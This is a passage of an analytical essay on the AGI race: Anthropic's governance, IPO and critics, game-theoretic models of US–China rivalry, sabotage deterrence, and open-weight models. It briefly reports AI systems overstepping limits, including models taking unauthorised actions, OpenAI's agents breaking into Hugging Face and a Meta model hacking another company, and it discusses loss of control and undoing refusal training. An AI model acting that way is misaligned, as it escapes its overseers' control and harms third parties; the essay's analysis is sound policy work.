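Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Amodei describes as an independent body, to protect its mission from commercial pressure. He notes that companies such as the East India Company have at times captured the state or behaved like one. He warns that neither governments nor companies can safely be entrusted fully with AI. That warning applies to Anthropic too, and he wants the industry to look for stronger checks than the Trust.

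The Trust has a narrow role under the scaling policy. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer normally decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether a model can go ahead, and then inform the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable anyway. This is a sensible place for a veto, because a company under pressure will find that argument convenient. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy itself. Formal powers also don't settle who would win a serious conflict. OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Altman, but he was back within days.

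Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press called the initial public offering the biggest ever, at about $81 billion. By the end of the day the company was worth about $1.76 trillion, according to Nolan. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

In a note on *Core views*, Matuschak complained that Anthropic never discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom would have strong reasons to speed up. The offering strengthens those reasons, because if Anthropic held back a profitable model, its share price would probably fall the same day, along with the wealth of everyone there who owns shares. But a listed company has to disclose its risks to investors, and one with so many shareholders depends less on any single backer than OpenAI did on Microsoft.

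The record is mixed. Anthropic risked billions of dollars of revenue in its dispute with the Pentagon, although it was still a private company then. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, so a short pause is possible even during a race. Nine months before the offering, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the reasons it gave would also apply to a private company. Delaying a finished model for safety reasons while a competitor was selling a similar one would be stronger evidence of caution.

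### Influence on legislation

Amodei says Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that require frontier developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He has since proposed binding federal rules. He and Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who asked in July 2026 for an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Nearly half of the signatories worked for Anthropic.

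These results are real, but mostly at the state level. In February, Anthropic itself said that discussions of safety had yet to gain much traction at the federal level. Critics also disagree about whether Anthropic pushes for weaker or stronger regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Amodei acknowledges that he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and Trump's adviser David Sacks accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers to get more regulation, which LeCun thinks would mainly hurt open models. Amodei rejects this, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Both accusations could be true if Anthropic supports rules that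 suit it and resists others, but any company with detailed views on regulation would face both.

The change in the scaling policy makes this part of the argument more important, because if Anthropic can't stop until everyone stops, it should be pressing for laws that would stop everyone. Williams and Freund found its efforts weaker than its own reasoning required. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He isn't sure whether it is right for a developer to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that it can do so more safely than its competitors. But he is confident that any developer who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

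People can also influence policy by leaving. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and that chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased it further. Coxon had an audience partly because he had worked at a frontier developer, so his case gives some support to both sides.

### The criticism of autumn 2026

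Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and thought neither was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't really absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

Some who stayed agreed with much of this. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about how seriously Anthropic takes the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, although he considers current models low-risk. Marks said that more senior employees are more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He was speaking for himself, but that fear is also his employer's argument for building AGI first.

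Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR two weeks before publishing *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), in which he argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. Anthropic has had no incident as severe as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, but he thinks that is partly luck. If he is right, a careful company's intentions matter less than the competition it faces.

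On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. His admission is a strong objection to any argument that well-paid people should stay in their jobs, though it doesn't prove the argument false. But if only the most safety-minded employees follow his advice, the companies lose the people most likely to object, and the public loses candid accounts like those of Hubinger and Marks. Leaving does more good if these employees are hard to replace and their work also makes models more capable.

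The broadest attack came the day before the shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. According to Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, they disagree on almost everything else but all fear a company that has come to believe everyone would benefit if it dominated.

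The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but wrong that it did so "quietly", since the company announced the new policy and explained its reasons at length. Warning about self-improving AI does conflict with building it, and Anthropic doesn't hide this. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute instead argues that Anthropic has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

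A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic has tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remains true to its original vision. The spokesperson is comparing Anthropic with other developers, whereas the statement is about whether its AI is safe at all. Both could be correct, because Anthropic may be more careful than its competitors and still be building something it doesn't know how to control. Being more careful justifies Anthropic's work only if AI would be at least as dangerous without Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". That is hearsay, but a leading developer could deserve this reputation even if it were the most careful one, because it would build dangerous systems first.

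### Each founder distrusts the last

People who feared that the wrong developer would build AGI have repeatedly responded by creating another developer. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI's other founders.

The argument for keeping a cautious developer at the front probably adds companies to the race. Anyone who distrusts the leading companies can use it to justify starting another, which the next founder may distrust in turn. Anthropic's founders included people who had left OpenAI after leading the training of GPT-3 and showing that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, so OpenAI had to compete with some of its best former researchers. Anthropic says that it can't stop because of its competitors, but OpenAI and Google can also cite Anthropic as a reason not to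 stop.

But other companies might have entered the market anyway. Once people knew that larger models work better, any company with enough money had a reason to build them. Meta, Amazon and several Chinese companies train very capable models, and profit or national ambition is enough to explain why. Most of the 12 companies with published safety frameworks were not founded in protest against another developer.

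The argument has probably affected which developers lead more than how many there are. The two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, both began with this argument. Without them, Google might have had a comfortable lead and less reason to hurry, or the same researchers and investors might have built another company just as strong. If others would have taken their place, Anthropic has added little to the race, and its safety research is mostly a gain. Otherwise, founders who believed AGI was coming regardless have helped to bring it closer.

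Some Anthropic dissenters have broken the pattern of leaving to found a more careful competitor. On the day of Anthropic's share offering, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Benton went to an organisation that evaluates other people's models.

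## The call for the United States to reach AGI before China

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders, but OpenAI's Altman and Anthropic's Amodei agree about China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that both have said a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. In this version of the argument for building first, "we" means the United States and sometimes its allies, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons.

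### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He starts with military power, arguing that superintelligence would give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this advantage to the one the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to prepare its defenses, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. The leader might even be able to defeat a nuclear power, if better sensors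 could find its submarines and tiny drones could disable its missiles before launch.

A dictator with that advantage could dominate other countries and would be nearly impossible to remove at home, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are and wants to preserve the competition and correction of errors that let societies find out, so his argument doesn't rest only on Americans having better values. That makes his moral argument stronger than most, but it would apply equally against an American government that tried to make its own values permanent.

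The U.S. government has adopted much of this language. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative" for the United States and its allies. Rendall and colleagues quote the president as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

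Amodei makes a more cautious case in his June 2026 essay. He imagines a data centre holding 100 million AI "geniuses", with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, making drones, weapons research and so on. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. But he wants a coalition of democracies, rather than one country, to have this power. Its members would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other. They would have to reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and ideally every country would join.

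This plan gives outsiders a way to join and sets conditions for the winners, whereas *The Free World Must Prevail* largely leaves those conditions to the American constitution. The Chinese government may not see the plan as an offer to join, because the coalition would try to keep China short of chips until it changed how it governs. The government could reasonably conclude that it had to catch up before the coalition grew too strong.

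### The race as a game

Supporters of racing often see a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent with the following payoffs, ours first and the rival's second:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives us 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Racing is therefore better for us in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the rival. So both race and each get 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced.

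The two philosophers then change the numbers in three steps. They first count the catastrophes that a race makes more likely for everyone. Then they allow that a lone racer might not gain enough of a lead to dominate. Last, they add the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war.

| What the payoffs include | Neither races | Both race | Only one races (racer, other) |
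|---|---|---|---|
| The view of racing's supporters | 3 each | 2 each | 4, 0 |
| Shared catastrophe | 3 each | 1 each | 4, 0 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 each | 1 each | 3, 0 |
| Benefits of cooperation | 5 each | 1 each | 3, 0 |

Counting shared catastrophe makes a mutual race worse, but with these numbers neither side has a reason to stop. Racing still yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. After the second change, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, but a state unsure of its rival would still race. Holding back becomes the best reply to a rival who holds back only when the benefits of cooperation are counted. The result is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman also found. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if the chance that its rival does so is above one third, instead of one ninth.

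As the two philosophers say, only the order of the payoffs matters much. Their ranking of a mutual race (1) above standing by while the rival races (0) is open to question, since they grant that extinction may be much worse than domination. If a mutual race were worth −1, a state that was certain its rival would race should hold back. If the second row's other payoffs stayed the same, it would still want to race against a rival that held back. This is the game of chicken, in which each side gains by convincing the other that it will never give way. A state that announces that a race is inevitable may therefore be trying to make its rival hold back, as well as making a forecast.

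*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. Economists normally expect competitors to delay an irreversible investment that could end in disaster. But in the paper's model, the winner's advantage is so large that the risk of coming second outweighs any benefit of waiting, and both sides go ahead no matter how large the catastrophe might be. This could happen, in the extreme case, because the rival would cause the same catastrophe whatever we did, so its size would make no difference to our decision.

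In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a state that pauses makes the outcome safer, so both states stop if they fear the catastrophe enough. Stopping is easier if the winner's prize is smaller, and moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all can also make it easier. The two papers differ mainly over whether one state's restraint reduces the total danger. It would if the rival slowed down in response, or if the rival's progress depended on copying that state's work.

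### How rivalry affects safety

These games allow only two choices, to race or not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful teams would be once they were racing. Each team has a randomly drawn ability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its ability minus its safety level, builds the first AI. The probability that this AI succeeds equals the winning team's safety level, and if it doesn't succeed, there is a disaster.

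Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose two teams each have a maximum ability of 1, and neither knows anyone's ability, including its own. If both start at safety level *s* and one cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so the gain is *x* × *e* × *s*. The loss is *x*/2, because the team would have won half the time anyway and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is 1/(2*e*). Under full enmity (*e* = 1), both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is one half. If enmity falls to 0.5, both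 choose complete safety.

If the teams know each other's ability, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. The second team can overtake only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by at least the size of the lead. At some point, winning with so little safety is worth no more to the second team than losing, so it stops trying. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2 under full enmity (1) and 0.4 if enmity is 0.5.

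Averaging over all possible abilities gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% |

In this example, less enmity always lowers the risk, while any knowledge of ability raises it compared with complete ignorance. Teams that know they are nearly level have the strongest reason to cut precautions. Today's developers are closest to the bottom row, since public rankings compare their models soon after release. Adding teams can also raise the risk, which is 80% with five teams, full enmity and no knowledge of ability. Competition among American companies would therefore matter even if China dropped out.

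The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that whoever builds the first AI settles everything, that every team chooses its precautions once, and that precautions always slow a team down. If ability mattered much more than recklessness, the risks would be lower. But the formula for the leader is still useful for judging the case for racing. It supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a larger lead allows more caution. It also implies that doubling the lead allows no more caution if enmity doubles too. A government that wants public money for a race has to persuade people that the rival is dangerous, which could increase enmity.

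### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe three kinds of danger in a US–China race. The simplest is that the United States could lose. At most one side can win, and a country that provokes a race makes its rival try harder. Aschenbrenner himself describes a scenario in which China steals a model that can do AI research, uses it with fewer precautions than the Americans would accept, and reaches superintelligence before them.

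The second danger is war. A race would speed up the automation of armed forces and leave leaders less time to make decisions in a crisis. Some governments have promised that humans will control nuclear weapons, but a weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might prefer a machine that could retaliate automatically. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments may also misjudge who is stronger, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. An army might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled its systems.

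The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the measures a country would take to protect its nuclear weapons. He may be right, but a government that feared losing its deterrent could still launch early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that small autonomous drones could do great damage without crossing an obvious line, so the victim might have to choose between accepting the attacks and escalating. These dangers are greater because China claims Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

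The third danger, loss of control, would affect the winner as much as the loser. Racing leaves less time for alignment research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one decides for everyone. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

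Solving alignment would leave the other two dangers in place, along with some ways of losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a gradual loss of control in which every AI does what its user wants. Companies and armies that leave decisions to AI outperform those that don't, so people keep handing over more, until human decisions hardly matter. A race between states would strengthen the pressure to hand over decisions, even if both sides had perfectly obedient systems.

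### A lead large enough to slow down

Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be extremely dangerous, so he wants the United States to win by a wide margin. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were safe, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, but a two-month lead would leave no time to spare. He considers a treaty fanciful, because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by cheating. He thinks the United States should instead use its lead to impose safety rules on everyone else. He sees a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, which offered other countries civilian technology and ultimately relied on American military power.

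The case for racing is strongest if China is certain to race whatever the United States does. American restraint would then not prevent the race or its dangers, but would make a Chinese victory more likely. A cautious country with a large lead might be the only one able to slow down safely.

But the United States doesn't have such a lead. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so a six-month stop would last about twice as long as the lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had earlier shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He argues that AI spreads too fast for a short period of unregulated development to produce a lasting advantage.

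A short lead could matter more if AI begins to improve itself. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, AI systems were doing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Fully automating this work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers and compress years of progress into months. A country with a three-month lead might then have far more capable systems than a rival whose AI had roughly human ability.

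That would widen the lead in ability without lengthening it in time, and safety checks take time. To keep its advantage, the United States would have to continue development through the period when Aschenbrenner thinks it may most need to stop. To gain more time, it would have to prevent theft and slow China down, which he and Amodei both want. Tighter controls on chip exports might lengthen the lead, but they would also give China more reason to see the contest as hostile.

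Rendall and colleagues question what would happen after an American victory. The plan assumes that China would not attack first, and that the United States could then intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that the winning administration would want to use its lead to work on safety. The Trump administration had announced that it wanted "global AI dominance", but in their view it had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

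### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a different way to stop a rival, which they call mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. A state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain by trying to build superintelligence.

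Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might delay development, but not for long. Destroying a data centre doesn't erase researchers' knowledge of better algorithms, and as algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually not need such large sites. Developers would also protect themselves better, perhaps by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in their software. As cyberattacks became harder, deterrence would depend more on missiles. A government might then attack a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was secretly training a forbidden model there.

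The threat works only if leaders on each side already believe that the other would carry it out. At present, many of them don't take superintelligence seriously enough to believe this. Deterrence could also make alignment harder, because each side would want AI that was good at watching, resisting and defeating other people. The two philosophers can't say whether deterrence or a race would be more likely to cause nuclear war. They prefer cooperation, but think deterrence might help if it delayed the most dangerous systems long enough for governments to agree on something better.

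### Is China racing?

Chinese companies want to build very capable AI. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Still, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. A company that expects AGI to be a valuable product has commercial reasons to hurry, but it has less reason to take extreme risks than one that expects the winner to rule the world.

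The Chinese government's aims are harder to judge. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found in 2025 that neither its public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the claim that China was racing to AGI. He concluded that this story had been created almost entirely by people and organisations associated with the United States. Rendall and colleagues largely agree, and add that some of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from favourable policies. They also note that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. It has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

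Chinese statements in 2026 showed more concern about losing control of AI. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers were warning about. On 3 November, the economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Later that month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

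The *Qiushi* essay doesn't call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's view rather than a change in policy. American leaders have issued similar warnings and continued to race. Talks between the two countries have produced little that outsiders can check. On 20 November, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019.

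This makes it hard to argue that China is certain to race whatever happens, as the best case for racing requires, though it doesn't prove that China would hold back if America did.

China's capacity is easier to measure than its intentions. The research group Epoch AI found in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work.

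In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. He thought China could outbuild the United States because in the previous decade it had added about as much generating capacity as America had in total. He was right about the energy, but so far chips have been the tighter limit. Comparing two sites can't establish how much computing power each country has, and China could divide its work among many smaller sites. Still, a rival with much less computing power at its largest sites would find it hard to pull far ahead, even if it remains good at following the leader.

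This affects *r0* in the earlier inequality, the chance that the rival gets AGI first if we abstain. If the United States stopped for many years while China continued, *r0* would probably be high, because Chinese developers are already close. If the United States only slowed down, Chinese developers might not overtake it soon, because they would have less computing power and fewer new American methods and models to learn from. The evidence therefore supports racing more strongly when the alternative is stopping completely than when the alternative is a more careful pace.

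### Repression at home and danger abroad

Critics of the race also object that a government can repress its own people without threatening people in other countries. China's use of facial recognition against protesters shows what its government might do with AGI at home, but not that it would use AGI to conquer or rule other countries. These critics think Americans should judge the threat from China by its aggression toward other countries rather than by its autocracy.

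Aschenbrenner has some evidence that the danger extends beyond China's borders. The Chinese government says it may take Taiwan by force, it has suppressed freedoms in Hong Kong, and its police have questioned the families of people who joined protests overseas. He also believes it wants a world order centred on China. But he admits that he doesn't know the Communist Party's intentions, and that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence.

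These examples make the danger to Taiwan, and to Chinese people living abroad, much more credible than the danger to everyone. Conquering a neighbour that a government claims as its own territory is different from ruling Brazil or France. But past behaviour may be a poor guide, because China has never had a decisive strategic advantage, and a government that could dominate others at little risk might develop new ambitions. Americans therefore have a reason to fear a Chinese monopoly on AGI, as do other countries, including China, to fear an American one, since they can't be sure of the next president's intentions either.

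A government in this position faces what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. Each side arms because it is afraid, and the other interprets this as preparation for an attack. AI makes the problem worse because the same model can design medicines, defend a network or break into one. An American effort to build AGI first might therefore provoke China into starting a competing project.

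Amodei also wants democracies to lead in case AI allows repression to become permanent. People in autocracies might then never regain their freedom, but powerful democracies would at least preserve an alternative. This reason applies even if China isn't aggressive. But to preserve an alternative, democracies need only be strong enough to defend themselves, and that takes less than a decisive advantage over China.

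### The winner's own public

The US government is better placed than any other to use AI against most Americans. China would have to overcome the US armed forces before it could police an American city, while the US government already has police, courts and tax records. Reaching AGI first would reduce the danger from China but increase the US government's power at home.

Aschenbrenner warns that anyone with superintelligence will find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, and he hopes that the American constitution will be enough to prevent this. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States.

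The race to AGI can weaken restraints on the eventual winner long before anyone builds it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, though Congress didn't enact the ban. The ban's supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. Abiri calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and notes that companies use it too. OpenAI and Google both invoked global competition when they advised the White House on its AI plan.

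Abiri argues that good rules often speed up innovation. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, so it is weak evidence about AI. Some safety rules probably slow developers down. But many of the rules that would protect Americans from their own government, such as a ban on agencies buying their location data without a warrant, would hardly delay AGI, so fear of China is a poor reason to reject them.

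Amodei's coalition is meant to solve this problem by requiring members to protect civil liberties. This condition would be easiest to enforce against small members, which depend on the others for chips and models. If the United States broke it, the other democracies could complain or leave, but those that left might lose access to the most capable AI. Enforcement against the United States would have to come mainly from American courts, voters and legislators. They could enforce the condition much more easily if Congress passed the necessary laws before a president commanded automated forces, rather than after the race was over.

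## Open models and shared ownership

Amodei's coalition would still leave the strongest AI in a few hands. Other people want no single party to win, and they propose plans that wouldn't require the public to trust one builder. Some would publish the models so that everyone has AGI, and others would spread ownership so widely that everyone has a stake in whoever builds it.

### What people get when a company releases a model

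The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code needed to study or rebuild a model. Most well-known open models have only open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none disclosed as much about its training data as the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

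Open weights still have some advantages over a subscription. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute listed some of them in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can run an open model without sending any data to its maker, and can adapt it to their own work. The maker can't change or withdraw it later. If someone at the company tried to slant its answers, as someone at xAI did with Grok in February 2025, they could only affect future versions.

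Few people could run the strongest open models at home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Most people would have to use it through a company that rents out the hardware, and that company could read or refuse their requests. But several companies can host the same model, so if one refuses a user, they can go to another.

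Open models are also cheap to use. AISI estimates that a simulated cyberattack of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A company that tried to charge monopoly prices for AI would lose many customers to models like these.

Releasing a model doesn't enable ordinary people to build the next one. That takes enormous computing power. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Everyone else depends on a few companies that can stop releasing their best models, as OpenAI did after its early promise of openness.

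### Meta's argument and Meta's releases

In *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, favours wide access to AI. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues that trusting an absolute power to look after people has historically turned out badly. That historical argument counts against relying on premise 3. He also says he doesn't understand why anyone who believes AI will eliminate most jobs would rush to build it, which is a fair challenge to developers who warn about AI while racing to build it.

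Access to the same model doesn't make people equally powerful. A government that has the same model as its critics also has police, courts and far more computers to run it on. A balance of power requires each side to be able to resist the other.

Meta's own releases are more limited than the essay's title suggests. It published the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). An independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases. Everyone gets the models that Meta decides to release, and Meta has changed its mind before. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) describes how Meta, which had long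 supported open models, changed course over the following year. By December 2026 the strongest American open-weight model came from Amazon.

Meta also has a commercial interest in openness. AJC (2026) quotes a supporter of open-source AI who agreed that shared access helps protect voting systems and other infrastructure from hackers, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models. The essay also urges the United States to compete with China, according to TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre of personal vision* (2026), so it argues both for spreading AI and for winning a race.

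*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. A company can shut down such a model on its own servers, but it can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

### How far behind open models are

Open models can restrain the owners of closed models only if they are nearly as capable as those models. Raschka measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open model had followed by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind at launch.

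Other measurements show a wider gap. Epoch AI compared models on cybersecurity in October, and Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would make open models look better than they are.

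These figures are for closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The plotters that Davidson and colleagues describe would keep the best AI for themselves, so their lead over everyone else would be longer than three months.

If AI greatly speeds up its own development, even a three-month lead could be decisive, and open models would be a much weaker check when people most needed one.

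A longer gap between frontier and open models is better for people who defend computer networks. AISI treats the gap as the time they have to prepare before anyone can obtain today's best hacking abilities without the safeguards. It measured the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. A shorter gap makes open models a better restraint on the owners of frontier models, but it also lets criminals obtain frontier abilities sooner.

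### Whether defence keeps up

A developer that keeps control of its model can look for misuse, block dangerous requests and ban users. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, and that people can often easily undo a model's training to refuse. Some open models rarely refuse even without such changes. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 attempted every hacking task and every potentially dangerous biology task, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

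Wide release also increases the number of people who could do serious harm. Suppose 1,000 groups could each use a model to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of trying. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A balance of power helps only if the other groups can stop the attack, so the case for releasing very capable models depends on how well defence works.

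Cybersecurity now provides some evidence. The code of a security fix for the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to find the flaws in older versions. The model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws, but they also have to get the update to every user before attackers finish.

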